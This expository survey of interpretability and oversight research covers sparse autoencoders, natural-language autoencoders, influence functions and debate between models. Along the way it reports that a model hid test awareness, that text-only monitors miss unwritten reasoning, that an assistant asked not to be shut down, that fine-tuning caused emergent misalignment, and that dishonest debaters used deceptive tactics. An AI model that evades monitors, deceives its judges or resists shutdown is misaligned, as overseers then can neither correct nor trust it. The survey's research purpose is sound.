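Another replacement for SAEs is an autoencoder that uses text in place of a learned dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They trained both with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to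 find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked their findings by other means.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities more than a year after DeepMind's had cut back on SAEs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that can help safety within about 18 months. This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also stresses that interpretability is now needed more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic also has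 to explain real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking". Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Did SAEs attract too much investment?

In March 2025 the DeepMind team speculated that the field had put somewhat too much into SAEs, and in December they said they had cut back because the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify such investment. They gave no figures for the field's spending in either statement, and both times they were explaining their own change of course. But the statements also went against their interest, since they had built Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs.

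It was reasonable to start working on SAEs. They had produced thousands of readable features where neurons had seemed to offer almost none, and an inventory of a model's concepts would have been very useful, even if the chance of getting one was small. The mistake was to expand the work so far before making quick comparisons with other methods. Linear probes had existed since 2016 and took very little compute to train, so somebody could have run a version of the harmful-intent test soon after the first SAEs appeared. Researchers instead spent much of 2024 designing SAEs with lower reconstruction error. In Kitcher's terms, the last few people who joined the favourite method probably added little.

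Reputation seems to have influenced the crowding. agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young researchers he was mentoring, and says opinion turned against them with the announcement by Nanda's own team. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that many people followed a trusted group into SAEs and then out of them. agarriga now meets researchers who say that SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else, which is harsher than anything the DeepMind team concluded. He thinks this is an overcorrection, and some work continues. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new kind of SAE that averages activations over a whole conversation turn.

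## Influence functions

Probes and sparse autoencoders help researchers find out what a model is computing. Influence functions are used to trace a behaviour to the training examples it came from. If a chatbot responds with a plea not to be switched off, its developers would like to know whether it is echoing a scene from a novel or reasoning about its own survival. They could delete a training example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes, but doing this for each of millions of passages would take too much compute. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

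### Deriving the estimate

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise R(θ), the average over n examples of the loss L(z, θ), which measures how badly the model does on example z. Suppose one example gets a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At the new minimum the gradient of this sum is zero. If the weights have moved by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R has changed from zero to roughly HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how quickly the gradient of R changes in each direction. So

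HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient on a test case t then gives the effect on that test case:

change in L(t, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Suppose a model with a single weight predicts y as θx, and its loss is half the squared error. Training on 100 examples gives θ = 2, and H, here the average of x², is 4. One training example has x = 2 and y = 10. The model predicts 4, so the gradient is (4 − 10) × 2 = −12, and removing the example should change θ by (1/100) × (1/4) × (−12) = −0.03. Retraining without it would change θ by −0.0303. On a test case with x = 3 and y = 5, the gradient is (6 − 5) × 3 = 3, so the estimated change in loss is 3 × (−0.03) = −0.09. The true change is −0.087, so the model would do slightly better on this test case without the example.

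H reflects how firmly the other examples hold the weight in place. If H were 1 instead of 4, removing the same example would move θ about four times as far.

With p weights, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes roughly p³ steps. For a model with 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Programs usually avoid storing H. They can multiply it by a list of numbers v in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and they can approximate H⁻¹v by repeating such multiplications. For example, in one dimension with H = 0.5 and v = 1, the program starts with r = 1 and repeatedly replaces r with v + (1 − H)r. This gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching H⁻¹v = 2. LiSSA, the standard algorithm of this kind, can need thousands of steps for each test case.

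The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of most neural networks, so H may have no usable inverse. Practitioners fix this by adding a small constant λ, called damping, to the diagonal of H.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few odd data points can distort a result. Frank Hampel published the influence curve in 1974, and Dennis Cook and others used related measures to find the data points that most affected a regression. Their problems were tiny by today's standards. One 1980 paper used 24 data points and a model with 10 parameters.

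*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into modern machine learning by using fast approximations of the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang tested it on a network with 2,616 weights that recognised handwritten digits. Although the network hadn't fully converged, the estimated effects of removing single training images correlated at 0.86 with the effects measured by removing them and training further.

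They also used influence functions to trace mistakes to the training data. In one case, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately leaving only four young children in the data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes about many other children. For one of these mistakes, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Looking at the model's weights hadn't revealed the problem.

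### The fragility finding

Three years later, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the success on one small network carried over to larger ones. They ranked training images by estimated influence, removed the top ones one at a time, trained the network further and compared the results with the estimates. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for a network like Koh and Liang's but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, which is much deeper.

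The estimates also depended heavily on how the networks were trained. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small network's correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Yet on a set of small photographs, several deep networks had higher correlations without it. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images tried.

Basu and colleagues also doubted the benchmark they used. When they trained the ImageNet model for two more passes with every image still included, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of deleting one picture in 1.2 million. They suggested deleting groups of examples instead and called for better estimators rather than abandoning the method, but influence functions still became known as "fragile".

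### The reply: a different question

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) identifies five causes of the mismatch. Two are real errors, from treating a curved relationship as straight and from inverting H only approximately. The other three arise because the formula estimates something different from what retraining measures. Retraining from scratch can end at a quite different solution, whereas the formula stays near the existing one. Damping keeps the weights closer still. If the original training stopped early, further training improves the model generally, regardless of the deleted example. In the paper's experiments, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch.

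They therefore wrote down the question that the formula does answer, under the name of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

average of D(new prediction, old prediction) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ stands for the weights at the end of training and D measures how far a prediction on the training data has moved. In words, the model should get worse at example z while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

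The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and three measures of the effect of deleting an example, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

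The contrast is large, though the test put retraining at a disadvantage. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 examples at random, and most examples have so little effect that noise can swamp it. Basu and colleagues had already found that the estimates were much better for the most influential examples than for ordinary ones.

The reply is also a little too convenient, because its target was built to match the formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts this more strongly than Bae and colleagues did, describing the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. A good match therefore shows that the algorithm computes what it should, but not that the PBRF is useful to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it is enough for practical jobs such as finding mislabelled examples, which is plausible because those jobs don't require an exact forecast of retraining.

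The discussion continued after the reply. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still called the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examined the earlier experiments. But the reply has become part of the standard account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, states that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions.

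### EK-FAC and models with 52 billion weights

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and Roger Grosse and Juhan Bae had worked on the 2022 reply.

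They replaced LiSSA with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It starts from a version of H that never has negative curvature and treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has 10¹² entries. But the gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal at its output. If the inputs and error signals are statistically independent, two tables of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the error signals, can replace the 10¹² entries.

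The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC corrects for it by keeping the main directions that the two small tables imply but measuring the curvature along each direction from data. This makes inverting easy, because the program only has to rewrite a gradient in terms of these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus the damping, and convert the result back. The program fits the tables once and can reuse them for every question about the model, whereas LiSSA has to be rerun each time.

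Retraining to check the estimates would have taken far too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster for several queries. Both did better than multiplying the two gradients together without H.

The method still had to compute a gradient for each training passage, which for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining. One solution was to look only at the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, but this misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. The other was to compress the gradients for many questions, hold them all in memory, and scan at least 10 million passages once for all the questions.

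The most interesting result is that larger models drew on more abstract similarities between training passages and the text being studied. In one example, an AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with this reply, and included one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another about a coalition government. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages share the reply's theme but few of its words. The same pattern held for mathematics, programming and passages in other languages.

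Although the models otherwise seem to generalise by meaning, they were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. If the prompt asks for the first American president and the answer is George Washington, a text that names Washington before mentioning his office should therefore contribute almost nothing.

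Grosse and colleagues read the results as evidence that this kind of role-playing is imitation rather than sophisticated planning, but the evidence is suggestive at best. They computed influences on pretrained models, while the reply came from a larger model that had also been fine-tuned. They also left out the attention weights and searched only a fraction of the training data. Most importantly, they say they did not address how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they care about. The PBRF stays close to the finished model, so it could easily miss a large reorganisation of the network earlier in training.

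### A poor showing in fine-tuning

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported a much less favourable test in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on data whose important examples they believed they knew. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with varying amounts of ordinary data. Fine-tuning on this mixture undid the model's safety training, while ordinary data alone had almost no effect. They then used each method to look for the training examples responsible for the fine-tuned model's harmful answers.

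The table shows, for Llama 2, how often the top-ranked example was harmful. DataInf is a fast approximation to an influence function. The last row shows a much simpler method, which compares the model's hidden states on the two texts.

| Method | Half the data harmful | A quarter harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients only, no H | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 |
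| Similarity of hidden states | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked a text about recycling paper highest. Influence functions also did badly at matching sentences by emotion or grammatical task and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. They did well on arithmetic problems.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, they argue that damping in this kind of fine-tuning makes the approximate inverse close to a constant, so H contributes almost nothing. This fits the similar scores of LiSSA and the method without H. Second, they point out that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, they call the definition itself faulty, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far from the starting model but had completely different effects on behaviour. This last argument is weak because the formula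 multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient on the test case, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

They didn't test EK-FAC, whose damping Grosse and colleagues had scaled to the curvature of each layer. So the results don't refute the work on 52-billion-weight models, which concerned pretraining anyway. But they make it hard to trust an influence score that nobody has checked by another method, and show that a calculation requiring a lot of compute can perform much worse than one requiring little.

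Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven models. Gradient-based methods agreed moderately with one another but little with methods based on hidden states or shared words. A developer who wants to know which training examples to blame for a model's behavior could therefore get quite different lists depending on the method.

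### Finding the data behind broad misalignment

Researchers have begun using influence functions to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found one example of such misbehaviour after reward hacking. Fine-tuning on bad career advice can have a similar effect, and developers would like to know which pieces of advice cause it.

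In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions ten times each. Another model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning. They used EK-FAC to estimate each example's contribution to the misalignment, removed a fifth of the examples and trained again. They compared this with removing examples at random and with using WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. For each method, they trained with 12 different random seeds.

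| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So the scores contain some information about the cause of the misalignment that a harmfulness rating doesn't. But filtering the data was only a modest remedy, since discarding the worst fifth still left a model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5% of the data. The most influential examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%.

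One of their checks is relevant to Li and colleagues' test. When half the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet EK-FAC was at least as good at choosing examples whose removal changed the model's behaviour. Recognising harmful text and finding influential text are different tasks, and a test that measures only the first may underrate influence functions, although the recycling example still counts against them.

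Scores computed on one model worked less well for another, so a developer can't calculate them once on a small model and reuse them for other models. Paulo and colleagues also didn't find out why certain examples mattered so much. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities had less effect than selecting by influence.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to estimate which training examples made a model's activations point more strongly in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than which made a particular answer more likely. That direction can come from a linear probe or an SAE feature. They fine-tuned models on four mixtures of good and bad data, removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained. On all four mixtures, their method separated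 good data from bad better than ordinary influence functions did.

They also tried a shortcut that needs no gradients and measures how far each training example's activations already point in the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while an influence function took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the inverse. The shortcut sometimes failed completely when the training data looked nothing like the behaviour being traced, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems. But it did best on a real collection of conversations. Training on the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8.

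### Why researchers came back

People never stopped using influence functions, so "revival" is a slight exaggeration. Bae and colleagues list applications from 2020 and 2021, including relabelling harmful training examples and learning how to augment training data. Then, in 2023, a leading AI company decided the method was worth a large investment.

EK-FAC, an approximation that takes less compute, made this possible but doesn't explain the timing. Other researchers had published it in 2018, two years before the fragility paper, as a way to train networks faster. It may not be essential for fine-tuning, where Paulo and colleagues found it only slightly better than comparing gradients directly, much as Li and colleagues would have predicted.

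Using the PBRF as the target did more for the method's standing. It gave Grosse and colleagues something to test EK-FAC against when retraining was infeasible, and it gave them a response to the criticism that influence functions are fragile. But the 2026 studies of misalignment don't depend on the PBRF. They returned to testing by retraining and removed large groups of examples, as Basu and colleagues had recommended, and the scores made a measurable difference. This result is better evidence that the method is useful than agreement with the PBRF is.

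The need for safety evidence best explains why anyone funded such a costly and imperfect tool. Grosse and colleagues begin with the problem that a model's output can't show whether it came from memorised text, reasoning or deception. The UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving funded Paulo and colleagues' work. If a developer urgently needs to know where a behaviour came from and has no reliable way to find out, even a noisy ranking of training examples can be worth having, provided someone retrains the model to check it.

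But that need isn't a reason to prefer influence functions in particular. Their advantage over methods that use less compute is clearest when the bad data doesn't resemble the bad behaviour. On the one real collection of conversations that Kowal and colleagues tried, another method did better than influence functions and was twenty times faster.

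## Debate between models, and the role of compute

Researchers can check an influence score by retraining the model, and a mathematical answer by comparing it with the known solution. Many questions people would like to ask an advanced AI system have no such check, and people may not be able to tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. RLHF doesn't help with these questions, because it rewards whatever people approve of. Debate is an oversight method meant for them. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them.

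Debate disappointed in its first few years. One of its inventors later concluded that he had expected it to work on models about a hundred times too small. If he is right, debate was a good idea that looked bad for lack of compute. The same could be true of other methods that researchers have dropped, though anyone can make this excuse for any method that fails.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two models. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a person picks one winner, the model that said the most useful true things. Developers would train the models by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself.

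In their example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

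In a debate over whether to vacation in Bali or Alaska, the models follow one line of argument, and the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both models always make their best available argument, that line is also evidence about the ones they left out. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game learns something about which is stronger, even without understanding the moves.

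The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent wins by exposing a single flaw. Defending one lie also tends to require another. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that the judge couldn't see. An honest player says a certain spot is a cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the picture shows a dog, has to call it a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green above or below it. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals.

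Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a question that would take the judge too long to answer alone. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so to reach 170 she has to misstate at least one of them, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. She splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and he again picks one that is wrong. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one more round.

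In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets the judge handle problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and they call the result an analogy. It does not establish that people judge well enough, and the paper lists belief bias, the habit of accepting arguments whose conclusions one already believes, among the reasons they might not.

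Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the only formal experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw six pixels of an image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar both saw the whole image, each named a digit, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

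The comparison favours debate in one way, because the judge alone chose among ten digits and the judge in a debate chose between two. But the liar could try all nine wrong digits and counted as the winner if any of them convinced the judge. The liar also had to commit to a digit at the start. Without that requirement, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

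### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They found many dishonest tactics and could counter most of them. For instance, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy, designed for models, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't base its answer on which meaning has since become useful.

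Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a mistake neither debater can locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that one of those two claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can also say that a valid proof must contain a wrong step that is hard to identify, and the two situations look much the same to the judge.

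Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anybody. But they found that a dishonest debater could make a comparable argument for every physics question they were studying.

In the prime-counting game, Bob can point to the false half only because he can count the primes in it. The 2018 proof avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without this assumption, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why even a very capable model may not have enough. The calculation behind the model's answer can be short even when a version in steps that a person could judge is too long for the model to write out.

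Larger models don't obviously fix this, since the dishonest debater gets stronger too. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a theoretical response, a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of finding the mistake. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Nobody yet knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

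### Experiments on reading comprehension

Reading comprehension became the standard test because it is easy to arrange for the debaters to know more than the judge. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, but the arguments didn't help the judges. Later that year they added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and this didn't help either.

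The second experiment was done carefully. Ten professional writers produced the rebuttals and earned bonuses for persuading judges. The researchers kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and some extracts, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw rebuttals as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

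The first clear success with people came a year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 19 people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having been told to defend the wrong answer. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one model tries to please a person who can't check its claims.

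The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in three of these experiments. In the 2024 experiment, from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters were language models.

| Experiment | Compared with | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-turn debate, 2022, human writers | Reading the story briefly | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Consultancy | 74 | 84 |
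| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Consultancy | 80 | 78 |
| More persuasive models, 2024, human judges | Judging without help | 60 | 88 |
| More persuasive models, 2024, model judges | Judging without help | 48 | 76 |

The 2022 and 2023 results can both be true, because the experiments differed. Parrish's judges could read part of the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add. They also read finished arguments and couldn't ask questions, while Michael's judges could question the debaters for as long as they liked, in exchange for a slightly lower score.

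Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at misleading judges that they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the correct one (74%). It was also a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. These weaknesses may explain why debate did no better than consultancy with GPT-4.

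The 84% figure doesn't reflect how confident judges were when they were wrong. Their score did, because it was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, someone who always says 50% scores −1, and someone who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores −6.6. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and worse than −1 in every other condition. They often picked the right side, but a few very confident mistakes cancelled nearly all the benefit over always saying 50%. This matters a lot for a safety method, because a developer would act on the confident verdicts.

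### Stronger models and weak judges

By 2026 researchers could test debate on much more capable systems. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a problem in logic, programming or mathematics. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was right. The table shows the percentage-point change in the judge's accuracy relative to a version where the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

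| Stronger model and judge | Logic | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | not reported | +7.6 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | not reported | +1.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | not reported | +0.6 | +1.5 |

The last row's gains and the +1.3 could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is good enough to check the critic's reasoning. Weaker judges only summarised it, or made arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check it. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. Without a critic, the Opus judge accepted every solution.

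This may offer only limited support for the 2018 idea. The judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening verdict, so the back-and-forth the theory depends on added nothing. Judges also tended to go along with the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge was right 88% of the time when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Julian Michael objected in the comments that nobody in this set-up has to defend a falsehood, which makes it more like a grader with some extra help than a debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version wasn't adversarial and plan to train models on an adversarial one.

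On mathematics with gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682 on the researchers' main measure, which balances success on right and wrong solutions. But a judge who saw only the solution, with no further explanation, scored 0.750. Debate therefore didn't improve on showing the judge the solution alone. It only avoided the harm that the proposer's extra persuasion did in consultancy.

People seem to have the same vulnerability. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. Lies were less persuasive only when a person was already confident of the truth. Confidence offered little protection overall, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Each person in the study faced a single persuader, so the result supports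 adding an opponent. The judge would depend almost entirely on that opponent to expose a well-made lie, since people do little to resist one on their own.

### A bad idea or a small model

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that his big miscalculation had been about scale. He had expected debate, and the related idea of breaking tasks into parts, to become interesting with models the size of Curie, the second-largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then sold, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He concluded that since most of what was supposed to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, researchers could have waited and spent the time on approaches that worked on smaller models.

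His explanation fits GPT-4's poor showing in 2023 and the better results with later models, but not the other disappointments. People wrote the arguments in Parrish's experiments and took both sides in Barnes and Christiano's, so a lack of compute can't explain those results. Parrish's format was probably too rigid. Obfuscated arguments are a problem with debate itself, or at least with every version of it before 2025.

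A method that fails only because the models are too small should gain on simpler alternatives as the models improve. Researchers can look for this before they reach the necessary size by comparing the method with a simpler one at several smaller sizes. In Parshakova and colleagues' toy experiment, the advantage of adding an energy term almost disappeared as the data grew, which is a bad sign for any method. Debate's advantage seems to grow as the debaters improve. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. That compares only two levels of skill, though, and the difference between the human and GPT-4 debates was not significant on its own. In Elasky and colleagues' results, the strongest pairs gained most, but they also worked on different problems from the others.

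It would help if people who blame insufficient scale also said in advance how much scale would be enough. Christiano had a definite expectation, so he was able to find out that it was wrong.

### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Two well-known essays make the general case that compute decides which methods succeed. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

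Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had back-propagation and most of the other necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks needed enormous numbers of simple multiplications. Ordinary processors handle instructions more or less one at a time and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics processors, designed for video games, do many multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Software was also an obstacle, because the popular programming languages of early AI, LISP and Prolog, suited the symbolic school's rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

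The other essay is Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), on why general methods that exploit scale beat built-in expertise. Saphra and colleagues describe a moment when translation researchers learned this. At a 2005 workshop, Franz Och of Google showed a chart of translation quality rising steadily as his team added text, up to more than a trillion words, with no new linguistic insight. Each equal step in quality took twice as much data as the last, and Google could afford to keep doubling.

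Both essays are better at explaining the past than at helping researchers choose what to try next. In 2006, a translation researcher who wanted to try something unfashionable could have worked on grammar or on neural networks. Holger Schwenk and his colleagues built a translation system with a neural language model that year, but the idea took almost a decade to catch on. Neural systems then came to dominate the annual translation contests within about two years, while the work on grammar led nowhere. Sutton's rule would have given the researcher a reason to avoid grammar, but no reason to prefer neural networks to the phrase tables everyone was already using, which were just as general and were then improving with scale.

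Hooker's argument has a similar gap, which she partly concedes when she says it is hard to know if an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She discusses capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips AI researchers use. Supporters can blame the hardware for the design's failure, while critics can say it would have failed anyway. Settling the disagreement might require a new chip, which Hooker says typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop.

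Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, worries that specialised AI chips may narrow the range of workable algorithms too early, but also points out that the hardware lottery concentrates effort on methods that people can make work now, as it did when deep learning took off on graphics processors. Researchers who ignored the available hardware would waste a lot of time.

Debate is an awkward case for the bitter lesson. Self-play is a general method that can make use of more computation, and Irving and colleagues compare debate with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing itself. But the rules of Go determine who wins, while the judge of a debate may be a person, whose judgment doesn't improve as computing power grows. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the person's verdicts, which saves time, but the model also learns the person's mistakes.

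### Who can afford to try again

Only somebody with enough compute can find out whether a method failed for lack of it. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) examined the topics of AI papers and found that their variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it leaned towards deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and processing power. That doesn't prove that companies caused the change, because researchers may have moved to deep learning because it worked.

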